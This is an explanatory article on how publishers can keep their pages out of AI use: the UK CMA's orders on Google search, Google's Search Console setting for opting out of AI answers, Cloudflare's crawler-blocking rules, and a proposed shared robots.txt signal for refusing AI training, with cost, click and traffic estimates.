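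Most of the duties became binding only on 3 December 2026. In August, the CMA said Google was already introducing parts of the control and some of the new data. It asked publishers to report their experience.

The CMA will judge the order by its results as well as by Google's compliance. It plans to look at how many publishers use the controls, what happens to their clicks and referrals, and whether Google signs more deals to pay for content. More deals would be the clearest sign that the opt-out had given publishers some bargaining power. Low use of the controls would be harder to interpret, because publishers might be content to appear in AI answers, afraid to opt out, or unaware that they can.

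### The fair ranking requirement

A publisher that opts out and then falls from third place to ninth can't easily tell whether Google has punished it. Google adjusts its ranking all the time, and a rival may have written a better page. A second order, which the CMA imposed on 17 June 2026, gives publishers some help with this.

The CMA's *Google search fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026) requires Google to rank organic results by objective and non-discriminatory criteria, including in AI answers. Google must also explain how it ranks them, give enough notice of important changes, and let publishers raise concerns about those changes and manual actions, in which Google's staff intervene against a site.

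If at least 50 publishers give Google feedback within 30 business days of an important change taking effect in the UK, the CMA's *Fair ranking CR notice* requires Google to pass the details to the CMA within 15 business days. Google must also provide a way to settle disputes with publishers it has manually removed from its index.

This supports the ban on penalties because no one has to prove that Google meant to retaliate. If a ranking change hurt many of the sites that had opted out, the CMA would hear about it and could ask whether the criteria were objective. It helps a single blogger less, because they can complain to Google but can't reach the threshold of 50 alone.

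### The case for separate crawlers

Supporters of crawler separation want the blogger to be able to refuse the visit itself. In the version that the CMA describes, Google would run one crawler for search indexing, another for training and fine-tuning, and a third for grounding. If the grounding crawler went by the invented name "Google-Answers", the blogger could write:

```
User-agent: Googlebot
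Allow: /

User-agent: Google-Answers
Disallow: /
```

If Google-Answers came anyway, the blogger could see the visit in the server's log and block the crawler with a firewall. An opt-out setting allows neither, because there is no separate visit to see or block.

Palmieri and Hufnagel of Cloudflare object that Google designs the opt-out, decides what it covers and runs the system that is supposed to apply it, which leaves publishers in "permanent dependency". They would rather give publishers a way to refuse that works whether or not Google cooperates.

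Palmieri and Hufnagel also argue that Google has a competitive advantage because it gets publishers' content for free, while its rivals may have to buy it. OpenAI, for example, has a reason to negotiate with publishers because they lose little by blocking its training crawler. Google's free access also discourages rivals from paying, they argue, since those rivals would be competing with a company that doesn't pay. If Google had a separate AI crawler that publishers could safely block, it would be in the same position as its rivals.

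Many respondents agreed, including the BBC, DMG Media and the Guardian's owner. Several told the CMA that separate crawlers would produce data that an opt-out can't, such as how often Google collects a page for each purpose. A publisher negotiating a licence could use those figures to show how much Google wants its content.

### Google's reply, and the cost of a second crawl

Google told the CMA that crawler separation would be an extreme structural remedy, with high costs, major disruption to Search and no tangible benefit to consumers. Microsoft also thought it disproportionate. It may have been worried about the precedent, because its own Bingbot serves both search and AI.

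The CMA published rounded versions of Google's cost estimates and added some rough calculations of its own.

| Cost of separate crawlers | Amount | Estimated by |
|---|---|---|
| Building and running the crawler and a separate index | Over £150 million a year | Google |
| Retraining models on the new crawler's pages | Hundreds of millions of dollars | Google |
| Costs to websites, hosts and networks | Hundreds of millions of pounds a year | Google |
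| Data transfer alone, for websites and their hosts | £25 million to £50 million a year | CMA |
| Google's extra electricity | £30 million to £45 million a year | CMA |

Google warned that its figures were only a rough guide, but £150 million is about 1.5% of what British firms spend on Google's search advertising in a year, so Google could clearly afford it. Its estimates of the harm to third parties and the cost of retraining are harder to assess because the CMA withheld most of the detail.

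The CMA's data-transfer figure is easier to follow. It took Google's index to be 100 million gigabytes. It assumed that an AI crawler would add about 30% to Googlebot's activity, based on the scale of OpenAI's crawlers in July 2025, and would therefore fetch 30% of the index every month. At Google Cloud's price of $0.12 per gigabyte:

```
100 million GB × 0.30 × 12 months × $0.12 = $43 million a year
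```

The CMA converted this to pounds, assumed no cost in the first year and discounted the costs in later years, which gave about £25 million a year. For the upper figure, it assumed twice as much data.

Few publishers would notice their share of the extra cost. If the food blog has 200 pages of 2.3 megabytes each, the second crawler would fetch about 1.7 gigabytes a year, which would cost roughly 20 cents. DMG Media and the Guardian's owner made a similar point about their own servers. The CMA replied that small costs add up across all the sites in Google's index. That is true, but the calculation doesn't account for the sites that would block the AI crawler and so pay nothing extra. Palmieri and Hufnagel think the total load might even fall.

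The electricity estimate is weaker, and the CMA calls its method "highly illustrative". The CMA started from the emissions of Common Crawl, a non-profit whose crawler made 0.04% of crawl requests, and scaled them up to Google's 45% share. It then multiplied the result by 50 because Googlebot also collects images and scripts.

### Why the CMA chose controls

The 2024 Act made cost more important because it requires the CMA to choose the less burdensome of two remedies that would achieve the same aim equally well. In its final decision, the CMA called enhanced controls and crawler separation "comparably effective remedies". After that, it could choose separate crawlers only if they were cheaper, and even if their supporters were right, Google would still have had to build and run a second crawler.

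The disagreement is therefore over whether an opt-out works as well as separate crawlers would. Supporters of separation say it does not, because it depends on trusting Google. The CMA answered that separation "would still require monitoring of Google's systems", since Google could pass pages between search and AI internally. The CMA also said that publishers could make an informed choice without the extra data on crawling.

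### Feasibility and trust

Some of the arguments concern whether Google can split its crawler, and others whether publishers can rely on what Google does afterwards.

Google seems able to build a separate crawler. It put a price on the work, which it probably couldn't have done if the work were impossible. Palmieri and Hufnagel point out that Google already runs nearly 20 other crawlers, and that OpenAI and Anthropic divide theirs by purpose. The CMA fairly replied that Google's other crawlers are much smaller than Googlebot. In May 2025, Googlebot made about half of all crawler requests, Google's image crawler made 3.3%, and its remaining crawlers made 4.3% between them. Running many small crawlers shows that Google has the experience to build a second one covering the whole web, but not that it would be cheap.

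Google's other technical objection is that AI is part of ranking. Suppose the blogger allows the search crawler and blocks the AI crawlers. Google might still want to run the recipe through a language model to judge whether it answers a query. If the rules allow this, AI will still process a page that Google fetched only for search, but forbidding it may make Google rank the page less accurately. Google told the CMA that it would probably have to maintain duplicates to keep generative and ranking models strictly apart, though some publishers disagreed.

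Whoever is right, this is a weak reason to prefer an opt-out to separate crawlers, because Google would face the same difficulty under either remedy. Any rule on training has to specify which models it covers, and the CMA's order already distinguishes models that generate answers from the rest of Search.

The claims about trust are better founded, but a separate crawler would only partly address them. The blogger could block that crawler but could not enforce a rule about what Google does with the copy Googlebot has already made.

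### Whether separation would keep search pages out of AI answers

Suppose Google had introduced separate crawlers and changed nothing else. The blogger blocks Google-Answers, the AI crawler, but lets Googlebot fetch the lentil soup recipe because the blog needs visitors from Search. Google then adds the recipe to its search index, which AI Overviews and AI Mode draw on, so the recipe could still appear in an AI answer.

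To prevent this, Google would also have to build AI answers only from pages that its AI crawler had fetched, and someone would have to check that it did. In January the CMA noted that separate crawlers would need further rules to stop Google from recombining their data. Much of the £150 million would go on keeping the data apart, because Google's estimate includes a separate index and limits on which products can read it. Giving the crawler a second name while keeping a single index would cost less but protect publishers very little.

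OpenAI's crawlers raise the same problem. A publisher that blocks GPTBot but allows OpenAI's search crawler is relying on OpenAI not to train its models on pages fetched for search. Separate crawlers let a publisher block all of a company's crawling for one purpose, but the publisher still has to trust the company not to misuse pages crawled for another.

Full separation, with two indexes, might still be easier to police than an opt-out. An inspector could check which of Google's systems had permission to read the search index. With an opt-out, Google has to apply each publisher's choice correctly in every feature that uses the shared index, including future ones. The CMA did not accept that separation would keep withheld pages out of AI more effectively, and supporters of separation have no working example at Google's scale.

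Publishers can do a little checking themselves under either system. The blogger could withhold the recipe, change its cooking time to an unlikely 23 minutes, and see whether that number appears in an AI answer. If it does, Google might still be using the withheld recipe for grounding, or it might have found the number on a site that copied the recipe. The test would reveal almost nothing about training. Publishers also can't easily run such tests in bulk, because Google's terms of service forbid automated collection of its search results, as the CMA notes. They depend on the CMA to use its powers to examine Google's internal systems for anything more thorough.

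## Google's setting for leaving AI answers

Google responded to the UK order with the Search Console setting, which it calls the "Search generative AI control". Publishers can change the setting in a minute, but they have had little information to help them decide whether to do so. A site that opts out loses its links in the AI answers, and Google can usually write much the same answers from other sites.

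### Changing the setting

A site owner whose control of the site Google has verified opens Settings in Search Console and then "Search generative AI". The owner can include the site in AI answers, exclude it, or let it inherit the choice made for a larger part of the same site. Every site is included by default, and the settings screen presents this as the way to maximise visibility, according to PPC Land's *google gives site owners a toggle to exit ai overviews*.

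The setting covers AI Overviews, AI Mode and the AI Overviews in Discover. Google says it expects to update this list. 9to5Google noted that the setting doesn't cover the Gemini app. Publishers can't leave one of the three features and stay in the others.

Search Console divides websites into "properties", and each property has its own setting. A domain property, such as example.com, takes in everything under that name, including subdomains such as blog.example.com. A URL-prefix property takes in only addresses that begin with exactly the same characters. A property with no choice of its own follows the closest property above it that has one. Suppose the food blogger made these choices:

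```
example.com                           Include
https://example.com/recipes/          Exclude
https://example.com/recipes/soups/    Inherit (so excluded)
https://example.com/travel/           Inherit (so included)
```

If a blogger sets the recipes folder on example.com to Exclude but leaves the rest of the site included, a lentil soup recipe in that folder stays out of AI answers, because a page follows the closest parent that has its own setting. The blogger's travel essays, which are outside the folder, stay in unless the blogger changes example.com to Exclude as well. PPC Land reports that the setting can't exclude a single directory, but Google's help page uses directories as examples of properties that an owner can set separately. Control over single pages is due in March 2027.

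Because the setting matches addresses exactly, excluding https://www.example.com/ does not exclude https://example.com/, which has no "www". Using the domain property avoids this. On a large site, different people may own different sections, and each can override the site-wide choice. Since October 2026, Google has promised on its help page to notify the owner of the top-level domain when that happens, as Schwartz (2026) reported in *Google Search Console Search Generative AI Control Page Adds Top-Level Notice*.

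Google says a change to the setting generally takes a few days to apply, and sometimes longer because old copies remain in its caches. But *We Opted Out of Google AI Search* (Shepard, 2026) describes a site that disappeared from AI answers within an hour.

### What Google still does with an excluded page

Googlebot keeps fetching the recipe page, and Google keeps indexing and ranking it. The search result still shows a text snippet, the main improvement over the older nosnippet tag. The page can still appear as an ordinary item in Discover.

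Google may use the page in ways that readers don't see, such as helping its systems understand the language of queries and other web pages. So the setting stops Google from showing the recipe in an AI answer or giving it to the model as a source, but it doesn't stop every AI system in Search from using it. The setting also doesn't change what a shop has agreed to in Google Ads or in Merchant Center, Google's service for listing products.

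The setting has no effect on training, according to Google's help page, so publishers still need Google-Extended for that. The two controls work independently, which gives four combinations:

| Search Console setting | Google-Extended | What Google may do with the recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Include | Allowed | Use it in AI answers, train future models on it, and ground the Gemini apps in it |
| Exclude | Allowed | Train future models on it and ground the Gemini apps in it, but not use it in AI answers |
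| Include | Disallowed | Use it in AI answers, but not for training or in the Gemini apps |
| Exclude | Disallowed | List and rank it in Search, and use it to run Search in general |

A blogger who wants nothing to do with Google's AI therefore needs both controls.

### From a UK test to every website

In January 2026 Google said it was exploring a way for sites to opt out of its AI features in Search. According to PPC Land, a senior Google executive told a London publishing conference on 11 February that letting publishers opt out of AI Overviews was a huge engineering challenge. Google began testing an opt-out setting with some UK site owners on 3 June.

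Website owners could see the setting before it took effect. Google said it would start acting on their choices on 17 June, according to Search Engine Journal's *What Opting Out Of Google's AI Search Features Means Now*. In July the setting began to appear outside the UK, including on an American account belonging to Jamie Indigo of Cox Automotive. As of 31 August, three months before the UK deadline, it had reached all websites worldwide, according to a note on Google's help page quoted by Schwartz (2026) in *Google Search Console Generative AI Performance Report & AI Control Live*.

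### The risk to Top Stories

Google says that a site that opts out gets no traffic or impressions from the AI features. This is the main drawback, but news publishers may also lose places in Top Stories, a row of news headlines that Google shows for topical searches. Publishers don't think of Top Stories as AI, but Google has begun to put it inside some AI Overviews. Southern (2026) raised the problem in *AI Opt-Out May Cost Sites A Google Top Stories Spot* on 28 July.

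The figures come from NewzDash, which sells publishers data on their visibility in news searches. It tracked trending topics and found the Top Stories row inside an AI Overview on 15.5% of the American results that had the row, and on 17.46% of the British ones. The row never appeared both inside the AI Overview and in its usual place, so a publisher excluded from AI Overviews would not appear in Top Stories on those pages. NewzDash gave no sample size or collection dates, though Kyle Sutton, who runs search for The Washington Post, said he was seeing the same thing more often.

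John Shehata, who runs NewzDash, thinks opting out "will likely remove publishers" from these rows. Google has not confirmed this, and its help page didn't explain how the setting treats an ordinary feature displayed inside an AI one. If he is right, a British news site that gets 100,000 visits a month from Top Stories on trending topics could lose around 17,000 of them, assuming clicks are spread evenly. Publishers could test this by looking for an excluded site's headlines in the rows inside AI Overviews. Finding one would show that opting out doesn't always remove a site.

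Opting out may also cost some publishers money directly. Google is testing payments to publishers whose work contributes significantly to its AI answers, according to *Should Publishers Block Google's AI From Using Their Content?* (Wilson-Beales, 2026). A site that has left AI Overviews and AI Mode presumably can't receive these payments.

### What the performance reports show

On the day it began testing the setting, Google introduced two reports that were supposed to help publishers decide whether to use it, one for AI features in Search and one for those in Discover. According to Google's *Introducing Search Generative AI performance reports in Search Console* (2026), the reports showed impressions (how often a site's links appeared in AI features), broken down by page, country, date and, for Search, device. They didn't show clicks.

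An impression count is of little use without a click count. Suppose the blog had 30,000 AI impressions in a month. Opting out would put 30 visits at risk if one impression in a thousand led to a click, but 600 if one in fifty did. Search Console included AI clicks in the site's overall total but did not report them separately.

According to Google's *Generative AI performance report (Search)*, the chart counts two links from one site in the same AI answer as one impression. The table of pages counts each page separately, so its total can be higher than the chart's. AI Overviews and AI Mode share a single total.

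On 1 December 2026, Google started adding the missing clicks and click-through rates to Search Console's generative AI data for sites worldwide, two days before the UK order required them for British publishers. Google is also adding "query groups", which sort searches into topics, and a site's share of AI impressions. Schwartz (2026) reported in *New Google Search Console Generative AI Click, Query & Impression Share Data* that Google cited privacy as its reason for not showing individual searches.

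When Google announced the change, it said that its AI features in Search send billions of clicks to the web every week, and that half of the sites with daily AI impressions have a higher click-through rate in those features than in Search overall. AI Overviews alone has over 2.5 billion monthly users, so two billion clicks a week would be less than one per user. The other half of the sites do no better in AI features than in Search overall, and some may do much worse.

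Early checks by outsiders were less favourable. Southern (2026), in *Google AI CTR Was Less Than Half Of Web CTR*, found that AI Overviews and AI Mode had less than half the click-through rate of web search across ten sites. Wilson-Beales (2026), in *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here's what I found*, found a lower rate in AI features on most of the sites he checked, though he says they aren't a representative sample. Between the two periods he compared, AI impressions in Search rose on every site while click-through rates fell on most. The gap was widest in Discover, where AI features made up a large share of most publishers' visibility but a much smaller share of their clicks.

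None of this contradicts Google, since most of the ten sites could easily fall in the worse half. Comparing a site's AI click-through rate with its overall rate also isn't very informative. A blog that many people search for by name has a high overall rate, so its AI rate will look poor even if AI answers don't harm the blog.

The new figures help publishers decide whether to opt out, but the effect on their traffic remains uncertain. Wilson-Beales calls AI clicks the traffic "exposed" by opting out, but the loss could be smaller because some of those readers would find the site through its ordinary link. Publishers also can't tell from the figures how many readers didn't click at all because of an AI answer. For news publishers, another problem is that Google doesn't say in its help pages whether clicks on Top Stories headlines inside an AI Overview count as AI clicks. If they do, a high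 click-through rate may have little to do with the AI answer itself.

### Clicks lost and clicks regained

Whether opting out brings a publisher more visits depends mostly on what Google shows instead. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 searches where an AI Overview cites the lentil soup recipe and the ordinary results also include it, the blog gets 3 clicks from the citation and 20 from the ordinary link.

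If the blogger opts out and Google writes the answer from other recipes, the blogger loses the 3 clicks from the citation. At best, all three readers scroll down and click the ordinary link instead. People who stopped after reading the answer will still do so, because Google still shows one.

If Google shows no AI answer once the recipe is unavailable, the blogger gets many more clicks. In the experiment by Agarwal and Sen, people made 0.61 outside clicks per search with the AI summary hidden and 0.38 with it shown. If the blog's clicks rose in the same proportion, it would get about 37 instead of 23 (23 × 0.61 / 0.38).

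| Clicks per 1,000 searches | Blog stays in | Blog leaves, answer uses other sites | Blog leaves, no AI answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the citation | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| From the ordinary link | 20 | 20 to 23 | 37 |
| Total | 23 | 20 to 23 | 37 |

The blogger can't choose between the last two columns. If *p* is the share of searches on which the AI answer disappears, and none of the citation clicks move to the ordinary link, the blog breaks even when:

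```
37p + 20(1 − p) = 23
p = 3 / 17 = 0.18
```

The answer would have to disappear on about 18% of these searches. If half of the citation clicks moved to the ordinary link, about 10% would be enough. A site with 10 citation clicks for every 20 ordinary ones would need about 36% because it has more citation clicks to lose.

For a lentil soup recipe, the true share is probably close to zero. Google warns on its help page that content from other sites will remain in the AI features and may look similar to the excluded site's own. A local guide that is the only decent source on an obscure permit has a better chance, although Google might answer from a worse page instead. Once other sites rewrite a newspaper's exclusive, Google can use their versions.

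This is roughly why two competition law researchers, Spencer Cohen of Oxford and Todd Davies of University College London, argued before the UK order that forcing Google to offer an opt-out would be "ineffective". According to Search Engine Journal's summary, they argued that it would neither protect publishers' business models nor give them a meaningful choice. Davies was a software engineer at Google until 2022. Rahul Jain, whose company Noble helps brands appear in AI answers, also thinks opting out will hurt most publishers more than it helps them. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but he is probably right that a publisher opting out alone would lose more clicks than it gained.

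A site's decision to leave AI answers can depend on more than clicks. A medical site might accept fewer visits to avoid having its name attached to a garbled answer, while a company that sells products may value a mention even if nobody clicks on it.

### Who has opted out, and one measured result

Evidence on how many sites use the Search Console setting is mostly anecdotal, because only a site's owners and Google can see it. Researchers could count the news sites that disallow Google-Extended because robots.txt is public.

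In November 2026, publishers seemed to be waiting for click data before trying the setting. *Publishers wait for click data before testing Google's AI opt-out* (Abu-Fadel, 2026), a summary of Digiday's reporting, quotes Chris Dicker, chief executive of Trusted Reviews owner Candr Media, as saying, "Everyone is holding off." He didn't want to switch off a large part of the company's activity without knowing how much traffic it produced. He also expected the data to arrive just before Black Friday, a bad time for a product review site to experiment. Josh Muncke of The Economist Group said his team hadn't tested the setting yet. Carly Steven of the Daily Mail said it still mattered to be where the users are.

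Some of the hesitation comes from the setting's design. Eilidh Wilson of the Professional Publishers Association, a British trade body, complained that publishers have to leave all the features or none. David Buttle, who founded SPUR, a coalition of publishers concerned with AI standards, thinks Google wants to send just enough visitors that publishers stay in voluntarily without holding out for something else in return. Google has made the links in AI answers more prominent and added rows of timely articles, which fits his theory but also fits a wish to make the answers more useful.

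Shepard, who writes a newsletter on search marketing, tried the setting on his own site, opting out for 28 days in the autumn of 2026. Before the test, the site had 500 to 1,000 AI impressions a day, about 10% of its impressions in Google Search. They fell to zero and returned almost as quickly when he opted back in. Search Console didn't yet separate AI clicks, so he estimated them by comparing the site's total clicks with and without AI answers. He put the click-through rate from AI answers at 0.9%, with a plausible range of 0.7% to 1.1%, against about 0.4% for the site overall. On that estimate, AI answers had supplied about 21% of the site's clicks from Google.

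Shepard compared total clicks, so his estimate already accounts for readers who switched to the ordinary link. That makes it closer to the traffic a site loses by opting out than a count of AI clicks would be. Ordinary clicks didn't rise to make up for the loss, which is what one would expect if Google kept answering the same questions from other sites.

Shepard also reports a "halo effect", in which ordinary results got about 2.3% more clicks while the site appeared in AI answers, perhaps because readers trust a site more when they see it twice. The numbers are too small to give this much weight. At 0.9%, the AI answers brought 5 to 9 clicks a day, which implies 20 to 40 a day from Google in total. Over 28 days, such a small number of ordinary clicks would typically vary by 3% to 5% by chance alone. The 21% is too large to explain by chance, but a seasonal change or a shift in rankings could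 still have distorted it. Shepard has also worked to win citations in AI answers, so his site probably had more to lose than most. He warns against applying his figures to other sites.

### Testing the ranking claim

Google says it doesn't use the setting as a ranking signal in the rest of Search, and the UK order forbids it from penalising sites that opt out. Shepard shows results for one search from before and after the change, and his site ranked first both times. This is some evidence against a penalty, but one search can't rule out a penalty that is small or affects only some searches.

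A better test would randomly assign a few hundred volunteer sites to two groups. One group would opt out of AI answers for a month while the other stayed in, and then they would swap. Researchers would choose some searches for each site in advance and record the weekly position of its ordinary link. Changes to Google's ranking systems would affect both groups alike, so a consistent drop among the sites that had opted out would suggest that the setting was the cause.

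Suppose that a site's average position typically moves by two places over a month for unrelated reasons. With 400 sites in each group, the standard error of the difference between the groups would be:

```
2 × √(1/400 + 1/400) = 0.14 places
```

The test could then detect an average drop of about 0.3 places, but it would miss a smaller drop or a penalty that affected only a few sites.

The researchers would have to record the positions of ordinary links themselves, because Search Console's average position includes links in AI features. That average could change when a site opts out, even if the site's ordinary link didn't move. Clicks would be misleading for the same reason. Collecting positions automatically would breach Google's terms, so volunteers would have to run the searches by hand.

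A single large publisher could run a simpler version of this test by excluding a random selection of its folders from AI answers. This would reveal a penalty on the excluded pages but not a penalty on the whole site, which would affect both groups of folders.

Even a clear drop wouldn't prove that Google had broken its promise, because the drop could be an indirect effect that the CMA accepts Google may be unable to prevent.

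## Cloudflare's blocking rules and the shared no-training signal

Google's opt-out setting works only because Google respects it, but Cloudflare can block a crawler without its owner's agreement. In July 2026, Cloudflare announced that sites blocking AI training would soon block Googlebot too. Cloudflare dropped the plan before it took effect and settled for a no-training preference in robots.txt, which again depends on Google's cooperation. On 30 October, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI promised to honour a single robots.txt entry that opts a site out of AI training by all three.

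### How Cloudflare stops a crawler

Requests to a site that uses Cloudflare go through Cloudflare's servers first. When a crawler requests the food blogger's lentil soup recipe, Cloudflare identifies the crawler, looks up what it does, and applies the rule the blogger has chosen. If the rule is to block the crawler, it gets an error instead of the recipe, and the request never reaches the blogger's own server.

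Cloudflare keeps a directory of known bots and marks some of them as "Verified". To earn the label, a company has to show that its bot identifies itself honestly and doesn't abuse its access. Cloudflare used to admit verified bots by default, but since July 2026 it has admitted them only if the site allows the kind of crawling they do. According to Cloudflare's help page *Block AI Bots*, a block also stops some unverified bots that behave like the verified ones.

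A line in robots.txt is a request that the crawler's owner can ignore. PPC Land cites measurements by the analytics company TollBit in which 15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached addresses that sites had disallowed. Some companies also interpret robots.txt narrowly. In December 2025, OpenAI removed the promise to follow it from the description of ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages in response to user requests, reasoning that a fetch started by a user isn't automated crawling.

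Network blocks can also fail when a crawler poses as an ordinary browser. In 2025 Cloudflare took Perplexity off its verified list after documenting undeclared crawlers that did this. Cloudflare can easily recognise Googlebot, but can't block it for AI without also blocking it for search.

### The July plan

On 1 July, Cloudflare replaced its single "Block AI bots" switch with separate controls for Search, Agent and Training (*Your site, your rules*, 2026). Agent covers software that acts for a person, usually in real time, such as ChatGPT-User or Gemini operating a Chrome browser. Training covers crawlers that collect pages to train or fine-tune a model. Site owners could allow each class of bot, block it everywhere, or block it only on pages with advertisements. Cloudflare reasoned that an advertisement shows the owner wants a person to see the page.

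The old switch had covered only crawlers with a single purpose, so a site could turn it on and keep Googlebot. Cloudflare now began to record every purpose a bot serves. From 15 September, it would apply the strictest rule that matched any of those purposes. It named Googlebot, Microsoft's Bingbot and Apple's Applebot as crawlers that combine search and training. For a blogger who wanted search but not training, the result would have been:

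```
Search:    Allow    (Googlebot matches)
Training:  Block    (Googlebot matches)
Outcome:   Googlebot blocked
```

Google could have avoided this through crawler separation, which Cloudflare strongly encouraged in the same post.

### Whom the July defaults covered

Press accounts disagree about who would have been affected, partly because Cloudflare announced two changes for the same date.

Cloudflare's new defaults would block Training and Agent bots on pages with advertisements and continue to allow Search bots. Cloudflare's post says the defaults would apply only to new domains joining its network. Search Engine Journal's *Cloudflare’s AI Crawler Rules Can Block Googlebot* explains that this meant new customers and new sites of existing customers. Citing Cloudflare's press release, it adds that existing customers on the free plan would also move to the defaults if they hadn't changed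 their settings by 15 September. Existing sites on paid plans would keep their settings.

The Decoder's *Cloudflare replaces its blanket AI bot block with granular controls* doesn't mention that the change was limited to new domains, which makes it look universal. The headline of *Cloudflare’s Web Crawler Flare-Up* describes Cloudflare as blocking "all AI training bots by default" but omits that the default applied only to pages with advertisements.

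The strictest-rule change applied more widely, to any customer on any plan who had chosen to block training, including those who had used the old switch. A blogger who had turned on "Block AI bots" in 2024 and forgotten about it would have started blocking Googlebot in September, unless they told Cloudflare beforehand that they wanted no change.

The two changes also interacted. Cloudflare's *New options to manage AI traffic* (2026) confirms that the new defaults would have affected crawlers that combine search and training. A new food blog with ads on every recipe could therefore have blocked Googlebot from all of them without the owner choosing any settings, even though the dashboard would have shown Search as allowed.

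### The risk of disappearing by accident

Search specialists quickly noticed this problem. The blog post *Cloudflare just changed the AI crawler defaults* calls it a "trap", because a site owner who ticked a box to block AI training would also have blocked Googlebot. It also objects to the default for agents, which would have kept ChatGPT-User away from the pages that earn a site money. Search Engine Journal warned that a network block is harder to get past than a robots.txt rule, and that a site Google can't crawl properly may eventually become less visible in Google's results.

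Many sites could have made this mistake. In September 2025, Cloudflare counted more than 3.8 million domains that used its managed robots.txt service to refuse AI training. Rijo reported that a year later about 17% of the sites on Cloudflare's network blocked training, while very few blocked search. These figures count settings, which some owners may never have thought about.

The plan would have put little pressure on Google by comparison. Cloudflare serves about 20% of the web's sites. If all the sites that refused training had ended up blocking Googlebot, the share of the web closed to it would have been:

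```
0.20 × 0.17 = 0.034, or about 3.4%
```

This is probably too high, because some sites block training only on certain pages and many would have opted out. Cloudflare's threat would have hurt its own customers more than Google. Google would have lost access to a few percent of sites, some of them important, while each of those sites risked losing most of its visitors from search.

### The August revision

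Cloudflare changed course on 21 August. Lee, in *Say it once*, Cloudflare's announcement, introduced Bot Preference Sync, which writes a site's dashboard choices into its robots.txt. Cloudflare adds its lines above whatever the file already contains and updates the list of bots as new ones appear. Lee's shortened example uses invented names:

```
User-agent: TrainingBot1
User-agent: TrainingBot2
User-agent: TrainingBot3
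User-agent: MixedUseBot-Extended
Disallow: /
```

The last name resembles Google-Extended, and would also let a site refuse training without blocking the company's search crawler. Lee gives a practical reason for keeping robots.txt and the firewall consistent. When one blocks a crawler and the other allows it, some operators use the mismatch as an excuse to ignore the file or get around the block.

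The more important change was a "Disallow" option for training. A site that chose it would refuse training in robots.txt and still admit mixed-use crawlers for search, provided their owners met four conditions:

- The crawler respects a no-training preference in robots.txt.
- Site owners can opt out of AI summaries.
- Site owners can see which of their pages were available for training, address by address, along with figures on their search results.
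- The company can show publicly that refusing training doesn't hurt a site's ordinary search results.

On sites that disallowed training, Cloudflare would keep blocking mixed-use crawlers that didn't meet these conditions. It still objected to mixed-use crawlers, but companies no longer had to split their crawlers to keep access.

Lee also changed the defaults. A new customer who ticked "I monetize from pages with ads on this domain" would start with training set to Disallow. Other new customers would start with no restrictions. A new food blog would therefore have kept Googlebot whether or not it ticked the box. Lee did not mention moving existing free accounts to a new default.

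Ten days later Google opened its Search Console setting to every website, which met the condition about AI summaries. Cloudflare's pressure may have helped, but Google had been testing the setting since June and had a UK deadline in December.

### The rule since 15 September

The July rule, which would have blocked Googlebot on sites that refuse AI training, never took effect. On the day it was due to start, Cloudflare launched a different rule that labels the mixed-use crawlers of Google, Apple and Microsoft "Accountable" and lets them keep crawling for search on sites that disallow training. Rijo reports that existing training blocks now become a robots.txt rule, so Googlebot should still be able to crawl the sites of bloggers who forgot about the old switch.

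The Training control now has four settings.

| Training setting | What Cloudflare does | Effect on Googlebot |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | Admits training crawlers unless another rule stops them | Crawls as usual |
| Disallow AI Training | Writes a no-training preference into robots.txt and blocks other training crawlers, such as those of Amazon, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI | Crawls for search; Google has to honour the preference on training |
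| Block on pages with ads | Blocks all training crawlers, including mixed-use ones, on pages where it detects an advertisement | Can't fetch those pages, even for search |
| Block | Blocks all training crawlers, including mixed-use ones, across the site | Can't fetch any page, even for search |

Site owners can still block Googlebot by accident, because the two Block settings now cover mixed-use crawlers, which they did not do until September. A blogger who follows older advice and picks Block to keep AI companies out will now block Googlebot too, and "Block on pages with ads" has nearly the same effect on a site with ads on every page. Cloudflare's help page adds to the confusion because it still has the July wording, which lists three settings and warns that any block on training will stop mixed-use crawlers. According to Rijo, the September announcement describes the current behaviour.

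The "Accountable" label is less reassuring than it sounds. In August, PPC Land found that no major operator offered the page-by-page record of training that Cloudflare was asking for. Bingbot had the label by mid-September, although Microsoft didn't plan to read the robots.txt preference until early 2027, so at least in Microsoft's case, Cloudflare seems to have accepted a promise to do so later.

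Cloudflare can enforce the Disallow setting against a crawler used only for training, such as GPTBot, by refusing its requests. With Googlebot, it has to rely on Google to honor the setting, as publishers already did with Google-Extended. Cloudflare publishes on Radar what it learns about each operator's conduct, but it cannot see inside Google's systems.

### One robots.txt entry for every company

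To refuse training in robots.txt, a site had to name each company's crawler or control separately and add new ones as they appeared. Cloudflare had solved this problem only for its own customers. On 30 October 2026, Kevin Kelley, an engineer at Anthropic, published an internet draft that proposed a shared entry, *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal* (draft-kelley-aipref-training-preference-signal).

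Kelley's proposal adds no new commands to robots.txt. A site writes an ordinary group of rules, but where it would normally name a crawler, it names a purpose, which Kelley calls a "policy token". The food blogger could refuse training on everything except a folder of free recipes:

```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /free-recipes/
```

As elsewhere in robots.txt, the longer matching path takes precedence. A site uses "Disallow" under a crawler's name to ask the crawler not to fetch a page, but under the policy token to ask companies not to train on the page after fetching it. "Allow" under the token expresses a preference in favour of training.

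A crawler that respects the signal will therefore still request the soup recipe (Sasson, 2026, *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*), so the signal doesn't reduce the load on the blogger's server. A blogger who wants GPTBot to stay away still has to disallow it by name or block it.

Sasson also explains that the asterisk, which normally covers every crawler not named elsewhere, never matches the policy token, so even a site that uses it to tell all crawlers to keep out has expressed no preference under Kelley's scheme. Every publisher that wants to use the signal has to add the new group.

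### The standards work behind it

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) already had a group working on this, called AI Preferences (AIPREF). It started nearly two years before Kelley's proposal, partly because of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Companies that sign the code commit to respecting sites' machine-readable preferences, according to *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (Cooper, 2026). Cooper directs the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre.

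The group has adopted two drafts of its own. One defines the uses that a site can accept or refuse, and the other sets out how to attach those preferences to web pages. IETF's *AI Preference Attachment* (2025) gives this example for robots.txt:

```
User-Agent: *
Allow: /
Content-Usage: train-ai=n
```

A server can also send the "Content-Usage" line with each page. Cloudflare has its own variant, the Content Signals line, which it adds to the robots.txt files it manages for customers. In July it began testing an extra field in that line that states how far a company may reuse a page, from storing nothing to reproducing it in full.

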